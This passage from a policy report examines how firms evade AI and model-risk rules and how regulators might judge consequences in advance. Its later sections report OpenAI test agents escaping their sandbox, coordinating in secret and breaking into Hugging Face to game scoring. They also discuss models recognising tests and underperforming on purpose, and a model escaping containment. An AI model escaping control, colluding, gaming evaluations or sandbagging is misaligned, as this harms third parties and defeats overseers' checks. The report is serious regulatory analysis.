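The American guidance of April 2026 deals with part of this, because the Federal Reserve's exclusion for rule-based software depends on whether a theory lies behind the software's "design or use". A statistician used repayment records to choose the points in the table, so the exclusion doesn't apply, however simple the table looks. If a manager had made up the points but the bank used the totals to forecast its losses, a statistical theory would arguably lie behind the table's use, and the exclusion still wouldn't apply.

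A bank could still argue in two ways that its points table is not a model. It could say that a model must be "complex" and that a few additions are not. It could also say that a model must produce quantitative estimates and that 620 points is not an estimate of anything. The second argument fails if the bank chose its cut-off by looking at how often people with 620 points default. The first is stronger, because the agencies don't define complexity. To answer it, an examiner would need the file that shows where the points came from. If a consultant supplied the table ten years ago and nobody kept the file, the examiner would struggle to prove that any theory lay behind it.

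The same problem arises in hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have some automated hiring tools audited for bias. It covers tools "derived from" machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, which should include a table copied from a learned model. But the city's rules limit this to tools for which a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their relative importance. Groves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this leaves out tools whose weights people set by hand, even if they set them to discriminate.

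No study in this report documents a bank or an employer that converted a learned score into a fixed table to escape review, so the evidence shows only that firms could do so. Motive would be hard to establish, since a simpler tool can be a better one. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. A court that replaced COMPAS with those two facts would have a tool that anyone could check. Because that tool could keep the same people in jail, a consequence trigger would treat it the same way as COMPAS, but some technical triggers would miss it.

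### Saying that a person makes the decision

The best-documented way for firms to avoid review is to change the human role in the decision. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

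The law combines a technical test with a test of use, since the tool must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

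Say an employer ranks candidates by an automated score (40%), an interview (35%) and references (25%). The law applies because the score carries the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the interview carries the most weight, and the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply.

The automated score may still determine who gets the job, because a criterion's influence also depends on how much it varies. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers give nearly everyone similar marks, with a standard deviation of 5. A typical difference in score then moves a candidate's total by 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 points, and a typical difference in interview marks moves it by 0.34 × 5 = 1.7. The score has almost four times the influence of the interview, although its weight is slightly lower.

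Employers can also wrongly assume that human involvement exempts a tool from an audit. In the city's own example, an employer needs an audit for a tool that screens résumés early on, even though it doesn't make the final hiring decision. The lawyer K.C. Halm told Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, that if a tool discards all but 30 résumés and people read only those 30, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject everyone else.

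Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of them in auditing, and read the comments the city received on its draft rules. Civil-society groups had often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. An employer may therefore be right that its tool is outside the law, but that gap may exist because similar companies asked for it.

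#### The study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the most careful study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for a published audit and a notice to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

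They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

These numbers are consistent with mass evasion but don't prove it. An employer with no published audit might have used no automated tool or never heard of the law. It might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool was out of scope. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or have received a bad result and withheld it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law because they don't know whether the law applies to it.

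Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, so the 18 audits don't establish a compliance rate. The rate would be 45% if 40 employers used them and 6% if 300 did. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students never applied for a job, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, but used them elsewhere. One employer that published an audit put a long disclaimer in front of it, arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

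#### What employers and auditors say they did

Fleischer-Black's report from the law's first months contains the clearest evidence of how firms behaved. Paul White, an auditor, said that several of his clients had been preparing for audits but stopped after the city changed its definition in April 2023, saying that people were involved enough in their decisions. Honest companies would also have stopped if the new wording really did exclude them. Showing evasion would require evidence that the companies' recruiters followed the tool more closely than the companies claimed.

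Some employers did worse than reclassify their tools. *Null Compliance* cites interviews by Groves and colleagues in which several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of white men and 40% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.8, and American regulators traditionally look harder at anything lower. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. The researchers regard the shortage of low ratios as consistent with employers hiding bad results, but not as proof.

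Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that some employers had instead stopped using AI in hiring to avoid the audits (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). This is lawful, but it's unclear whether it helps applicants, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters who take over, and some of Schulman's clients worried that older methods such as alumni networks would reach fewer minority candidates. These employers seem to have done what Bryson warned a firm might do, which is to choose its technique for legal convenience.

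Published audits became more common. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. That is still very few for a city with many thousands of employers, but we can't tell how many are missing without knowing how many employers were required to publish one.

#### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement relies on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

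Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 problems concerned such things as the quality of those audits and the independence of the auditors, so they don't prove that firms were escaping the law. The sample included no companies that had declared themselves out of scope. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows how badly the city checked the firms that had published audits, but it can't show how many firms didn't come forward.

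The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But nobody has collected such evidence, and complaints are unlikely to provide it because, as in Colorado, a company that wrongly considers itself exempt sends no notice that would prompt people to complain.

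Employers can avoid many use-based triggers by giving a human a role in the decision, but how easily they can do so depends on the wording. New York's rule does not apply if any other criterion weighs as much as the tool's output. Colorado's test applies if the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, so it would still cover an employer that gives the tool's output a weight of 33% and two other criteria 34% and 33%.

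### Declaring a use minor

A firm can also admit that its tool does a regulated job but say that the tool's part in it is small. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act allows this for uses on the high-risk list. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

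A program that converts job applications to a common format would probably qualify as preparatory work, but one that ranks the applicants would not. A language model that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its work is preparatory, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification can decide the outcome before the recruiter reads the application.

The exemption doesn't apply to listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability or performance at work. The bank's credit score does this, so if it counts as an AI system, the bank can't exempt it by calling it preparatory. To avoid the Act's high-risk duties, the bank would do better to use the technical half of the trigger and argue that a logistic regression isn't AI.

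A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for exempt systems, but the Parliament and the Council kept it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists registration among the terms of the May 2026 deal. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The duties for listed uses start only in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers will use the exemption.

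Providers may have a lot of room to choose how their systems are classified. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, sorted 106 AI systems by the draft EU AI Act's categories. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The Act's strict duties would have covered 58% of the sample if providers had classified every unclear system as high-risk, but they could have reduced that to 18% without lying. The exact shares mean little today, because the final Act differs from the draft and the sample wasn't random. But when a system's category is unclear, an authority that rejects the provider's classification will usually have trouble showing bad faith.

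American banks have a similar choice when they decide whether a model is material. Suppose a bank treats any model that covers less than $250 million of loans as immaterial. A single model for a $1.2 billion portfolio would be material, but if the bank fits a separate version for each of 12 regions, each version would cover about $100 million and count as immaterial. The April guidance partly addresses this by recommending that banks consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. A bank that ranks its models one at a time would still miss that combined risk.

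#### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

The US government requires its own agencies to document the same kind of declaration. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, such as screening job applicants or deciding who can receive a public benefit. An agency may decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but it must record its reasons. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required safeguard, after a written assessment that following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

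A use with a waiver stays in the high-impact group, where anyone can see that a safeguard is missing, but a use that an agency has declared not to be high-impact leaves the group. The 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory exclude those removed this way, so the total can't show how often agencies overrode the presumption or whether they were right to.

Even so, when a federal agency considers an AI use harmless, that use normally stays on the agency's inventory, where a journalist or an auditor can question the label. An employer in New York that considers its tool exempt leaves no such record.

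The agencies may also have had little need to reclassify their tools, since Brookings found gaps in their information about safeguards. An organisation that can accept the strict label without finishing the required work gains little by disputing it. Similarly, in New York, ignoring the law has been cheaper for employers than redesigning a hiring process to fall outside it.

### Staying below a size line

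The best statistical evidence of avoidance comes from size thresholds, because economists can count the firms on each side. If firms ignored a threshold, the number of firms would change smoothly around it. Suppose the pattern elsewhere suggests about 100 firms in the band just below a threshold and 95 in the band just above, but the data show 130 and 65. About 30 firms then seem to have kept their actual or reported size below the threshold.

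Economists have found firms clustering just below regulatory thresholds in several countries. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in 2016 that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms with revenue above €6 million more closely. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that firms clustered just below that figure, and judged from other numbers the firms reported that most of the clustering came from under-reported sales. In the United States, Alvero, Ando and Xiao used the clustering of banks below the asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, to estimate what the rules cost. Their estimate was substantial, but much lower than the banks' own.

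A cluster of firms just below a threshold shows that firms respond to it, but not whether they limit their size or misreport it. A French company that stops hiring at 49 employees obeys the law, though it may harm its own growth, while a Spanish company that hides €200,000 of sales breaks the law. Researchers need other records to tell the two responses apart. In 2022, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared French companies' declarations with payroll data and concluded that part of the cluster at 49 came from under-reporting.

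Nobody has shown that AI models cluster just below a compute threshold, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting it. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, an average-sized error could make a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the EU's threshold, appear to have used anywhere from 0.4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵. Also, only a few dozen models are near the threshold, compared with the thousands of firms in the French and Spanish studies.

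Revenue is easier to check than compute, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, and harder to hold down without misreporting. A developer with $490 million in revenue can stay out of California's strict tier by turning customers away, but a growing company is unlikely to do that for long to avoid writing a safety framework. Keeping a training run a little smaller is less of a sacrifice, especially when better algorithms or more computation at run time can make up the difference. On this evidence, a compute threshold is probably easier to stay under than a revenue threshold, though the Spanish firms show that reported revenue can also be false.

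### Making misclassification harder

Wendel and ProSight recommend that banks write down why they treat a tool as they do. Longman would put a decision tree in the bank's policy so that different reviewers reach the same answer. Kevin Oden, a model-risk specialist quoted by ProSight, says the new guidance gives banks "flexibility, not a pass". Nobody seems to have tested whether written reasons reduce misclassification. They would at least help to distinguish evasion from disagreement, because a reason recorded before an examiner asks is more believable than one supplied afterwards. It is also easier to punish a bank for giving a false reason in writing than for giving none.

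A written reason is of little use if nobody can find it, so a regime also needs a list of the tools it leaves out. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes an inventory of models but doesn't call for a list of other tools. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. Canada comes closer by requiring institutions to record six facts even about exempt models, but a tool wrongly classified as a non-model would still be missing.

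With a list, a reviewer can check a sample. Suppose a bank has excluded 900 tools and 5% of them belong under review. If an examiner draws 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

At an hour each, that is less than two weeks' work for one person.

The sample can also show whether the mistakes are mostly in one direction. Suppose an independent reviewer classifies 200 tools from both the model inventory and the excluded list, without seeing the bank's answers, and disagrees with the bank about 20. If the bank and the reviewer apply the same standard and merely make errors, the bank should have wrongly left out about ten of the 20 and wrongly included the other ten. If it left out 18, chance is a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives at least 18 heads in 20 tosses about once in 5,000 tries. The bank might still sincerely hold a narrower view of the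 definition, but the examiner would know that the difference was systematic and could ask whether it was largest for the tools that cost most to review.

Outside auditors can check a firm's decision that a tool is exempt only if someone asks them to. In New York, they test tools that employers have already accepted are covered, so they have no reason to examine exemption decisions. The employer also chooses and pays them, which limits their independence. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the rules on data were so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give excellent results.

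The impact ratio can also hide disparities within individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. Across both jobs, the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the merged ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity.

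Evidence from outside AI suggests that changing who pays the auditor helps a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI tools, because pollution is easier to measure than a score's influence on a recruiter. But auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit have the same incentive to report favorably, and a city could assign auditors at random too.

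Penalties matter only in proportion to the chance of being caught. In New York an employer can owe up to $500 for the first day of a violation and $1,500 for each later day, or $546,500 for a full year. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented price), publishing one is cheaper once the chance of paying a full year's fine exceeds about 4%. But a bad audit may also provoke a discrimination lawsuit. If the employer puts the expected cost of a lawsuit at $100,000, it will comply only if it thinks the chance of the fine is above 22%. By September 2024, more than a year after enforcement could begin, the city hadn't brought any cases. Checking a few dozen employers at random might therefore have done much more than doubling the fine, which would have had no effect.

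The EU's AI Act treats deliberate misclassification more harshly than honest mistakes. If an authority finds that a system declared exempt is really high-risk, the provider must bring it into line with the rules, and faces a fine if it doesn't. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements, it can fine the provider straight away, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most companies, whichever is higher. This is sensible when the boundary is as unclear as appliedAI found, but a provider with a plausible argument on file risks little by claiming the exemption and waiting for somebody to object.

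## Whether consequences can be judged in advance

Applying a consequence trigger before any harm has happened requires someone to estimate what a tool's failure or misuse would do. Critics doubt that anyone can do this for a language model that thousands of customers use in different ways.

The forecast can be rough, because it only has to show whether a tool falls above or below the threshold for review. In the earlier example, the payment program had one chance in a thousand of failing each year, and a $10,000 review would prevent half of the failures. The review therefore pays for itself if a failure would cost more than $20 million. The true figure was $50 million, but the bank would have made the right decision if it had guessed $30 million or $300 million. A forecast fails when plausible guesses fall both far above and far below the threshold. That can happen because a tool has no fixed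 use, because its use changes after approval, or because it does damage before anyone uses it.

### Models with no fixed use

Suppose the company that made the bank's memo writer has 10,000 other customers, and ten of them use its model for work in which a mistake could cost $5 million. For the rest, mistakes cost almost nothing. If the company surveys 200 of these customers at random, it has only an 18% chance of finding any of the ten, so it could easily conclude that its model is harmless.

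Each customer can forecast the harm from its own use much better than the developer can, which is a reason to put duties on customers, as Colorado does. But this approach misses both flaws that affect all customers and deliberate misuse, since someone who plans to hack a power company won't disclose it.

### When a tool's use drifts

A correct forecast of a tool's consequences can also become wrong when people start using the tool for something else. ProPublica reported in 2016 that a Wisconsin judge had seen a defendant's high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, then rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months after the tool's creator, Tim Brennan, testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. Anyone who had reviewed COMPAS only as a way to choose treatment programmes would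 have had no reason to consider longer prison sentences.

Drift is hard to notice because each step is small. At the invented bank, a loan officer might start by having the memo writer tidy up his notes on an applicant. A month later he asks it to summarise the whole file, then to pick out the weakest applications. By the summer he reads only the applications it ranks highest, so the bank has a lending tool that nobody decided to introduce.

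Banks can reassess a tool when its use changes, and regulators such as Britain's already ask them to compare intended with actual use. How well this works depends on how often banks check. Suppose a bank has 2,000 low-tier tools, and 100 of them shift to more serious uses each year. If it checks every tool once a year, a change goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about 50 tools are in more serious use without review at any time. Checking every quarter reduces that to about 12. At 15 minutes per tool and $100 an hour, it also raises the yearly cost from $50,000 to $200,000.

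These figures depend on staff noticing the drift and reporting it. A bank can rely less on its staff if it restricts what the tool can reach. If the memo writer has no access to customer files, the loan officer has to request it, and his request can prompt a new assessment. He could still paste in a file by hand, so the bank would need to block or log that too. An organisation that controls its own tools can therefore manage drift, but a developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download has no such control.

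### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The AI agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

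OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other when they should have been working separately. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

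Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but the investigators understood that OpenAI had never set up that check.

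The numbers are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

The known damage was limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. The same behaviour could have done far more harm to a different target.

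A trigger based on a product's use would have had nothing to apply to, since the test had no customer and no intended purpose of the kind identified from sales material under EU law. Even officials have found it hard to describe the incident without using product terms. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but the attack came from an internal test.

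This is a strong objection to triggers that start at release, but a weaker one to consequence triggers in general, because a test is also a use. It has a purpose and a setting, so a reviewer can ask what would happen if it went wrong. OpenAI was about to run tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks with their safeguards off. It would have been enough for a reviewer to see that agents built to hack might do so outside the test, and to have someone check the isolation first, without predicting that the agents would organise themselves or choose Hugging Face.

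People disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack should have been foreseen. One of the investigators titled a post on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But there had been a warning in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape its isolated test environment. According to KQED, the model escaped and then went further than the researcher had asked. These accounts are consistent if the scale of the attack was surprising but the possibility of an escape was not, and a trigger based on consequences requires foreseeing only that possibility.

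OpenAI now treats development itself as a source of harm. After the incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements. It says its safeguards for released products would have prevented the attack, but they weren't in place during the test.

### Capability as a stand-in for consequences

If nobody can list a model's uses, a regulator can still ask what the model is able to do. A capability threshold is based on a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers without help. Testers design tasks that require the ability and run the model on them, usually with its safeguards off to find out the most it could do. If the model does well enough, it crosses the threshold and stricter duties apply.

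OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "Critical" level for cybersecurity by what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

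At an earlier stage of testing, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A regime could treat a model in that position as having crossed the threshold until the developer shows otherwise, so slow or inconclusive tests wouldn't delay the safeguards.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from a simulated company network it had built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run cost $168. AISI had reported the first model to beat its simulation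 of a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

A capability threshold is closer to a consequence trigger than a technical one, because two models that can do the same damage get the same rating even if their designs and training compute differ. The rating also depends on the world outside the model. If companies improved their security so much that GPT-6 Astra could no longer break in, the model would fall below OpenAI's threshold, even though its parameters and the amount of compute used to train it would be unchanged.

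But capability covers only part of what a consequence trigger needs. It helps to estimate *L*, the damage a model could do, but is much less useful for estimating *p*, which also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. A model is just as capable on a locked computer as on a public website. Capability also has little to do with the harm that comes from relying on a tool. England's COVID spreadsheet had no dangerous abilities, and neither does the bank's reserve spreadsheet. The threshold is useful for judging the risk of misuse and of models acting by themselves, but it wouldn't help the bank sort its four tools.

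### What capability tests can miss

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which AISI's test differed from a real attack. No human defenders were watching the network, which was small and had no real users. One standard protection was switched off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. All of this made the attack easier. But AISI also thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a person guiding them. The models could therefore do better or worse in a real attack than they did in the test.

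Evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened", which is about as vague as "complex" in the American definition of a bank model.

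Test scores can be too high if a model has seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it wrote a new version with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. The model still did far better than its predecessor on the new version.

Low scores deserve even more suspicion, partly for statistical reasons. A model that succeeds in all 12 of its runs very probably has a true success rate above 78%, but the rate for a model that fails all 12 could still be as high as 22%. At $168 a run, an attacker with a 22% success rate could expect to spend less than $1,000 to get in.

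A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could do worse on purpose and so stay below a capability threshold. It can't easily fake an ability it lacks, so a high score is still good evidence of danger.

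Tests of what a model chooses to do are more vulnerable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps to see whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the traps, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

The most worrying gap is that agents can do things in a group that they can't do alone. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack alongside a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical, and it later failed every run of AISI's test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours.

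Scale makes this harder to test for. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start something like that message board. A test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, but a run with 30,000 agents has a 95% chance. If hundreds of other agents then follow it, the test will have missed their behaviour too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. The warning is still sound, though OpenAI did look in this case and gave its own model the highest rating. It did so under rules it had written itself and soon after a public embarrassment. A law triggered by capability would need outside testers with a right of access.

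### Incident reports and the California lawsuit

Regulators can avoid forecasting consequences by waiting until something goes wrong, for example by having developers report incidents and stepping in when they do. But according to KQED, California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack did none of the serious harm that triggers reporting and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

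The other way is liability. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

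The lawsuit has some advantages as a trigger. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses of every kind, so it reached an internal test that the state's AI law had missed. California doesn't need to prove that an agent is an "AI system", count anyone's training compute or find the test on a list of uses. The state is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works in future, so the case isn't only about past damage.

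The legal response was slow, however. The attack took place in July, the state served a subpoena on 30 September, and the lawsuit followed about four months after the attack. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The penalties are also hard to predict, because they depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion.

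Liability for carelessness also depends on foresight. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is right, a reviewer with the same information could have acted in June. If nobody could have foreseen the attack, an advance review might have missed it, but any claim that OpenAI was careless would also be weaker. Strict liability avoids this problem because a company pays whether or not it was careless. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended effects may work this way.

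Lawsuits can also discourage the reports that regulators depend on. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, Xinhua reports, and the state is now using the larger number against it. Wijk and colleagues say that while writing their report, they kept in mind that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. Aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report near misses to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI would give regulators warnings before serious harm occurs, without requiring anyone to forecast it. It would have to allow lawsuits over the harm itself, or developers could use it to escape responsibility.

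### When waiting is acceptable

Waiting for harm to occur before acting works best when the harm is small, reversible and easy to trace to its cause. If the harm is small, the company responsible can afford to pay for it. If it is reversible, the payment or correction puts the victim back where they were. If it is traceable, the victim knows which company to ask for a remedy.

| Harm | Small? | Reversible? | Traceable? | Acceptable to wait? |
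|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small loan wrongly refused | For the bank, but perhaps not for the applicant | Sometimes | Often not | Only if applicants get an explanation and a new decision |
| A $50 million payment sent wrongly | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| A badly understated loan-loss reserve | No | Not if the bank fails | Eventually | No |
| A break-in by agents under test | Nobody knows beforehand | Not if data has leaked | Only with the developer's records | No |

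Poor traceability weakens a company's financial incentive to prevent harm. If a company causes $1 million of harm a year but victims can trace only a tenth of it, the company expects to pay $100,000 and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A court could in theory correct this by multiplying the damages by ten, but only if the company can pay. If a developer with $50 million in assets causes $2 billion of damage, it will lose at most 2.5% of that amount, whatever the court awards.

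The July attack was also hard to trace. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own tests. A smaller victim might never have noticed the intrusion, and an outsider could not have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

Waiting also works only if there is time to react between the first harm and the next. A bank that finds one bad memo can correct the template before the following week, but agents can act faster than any regulator. In July, three days passed between the first message on the agents' main board and the start of the attack.
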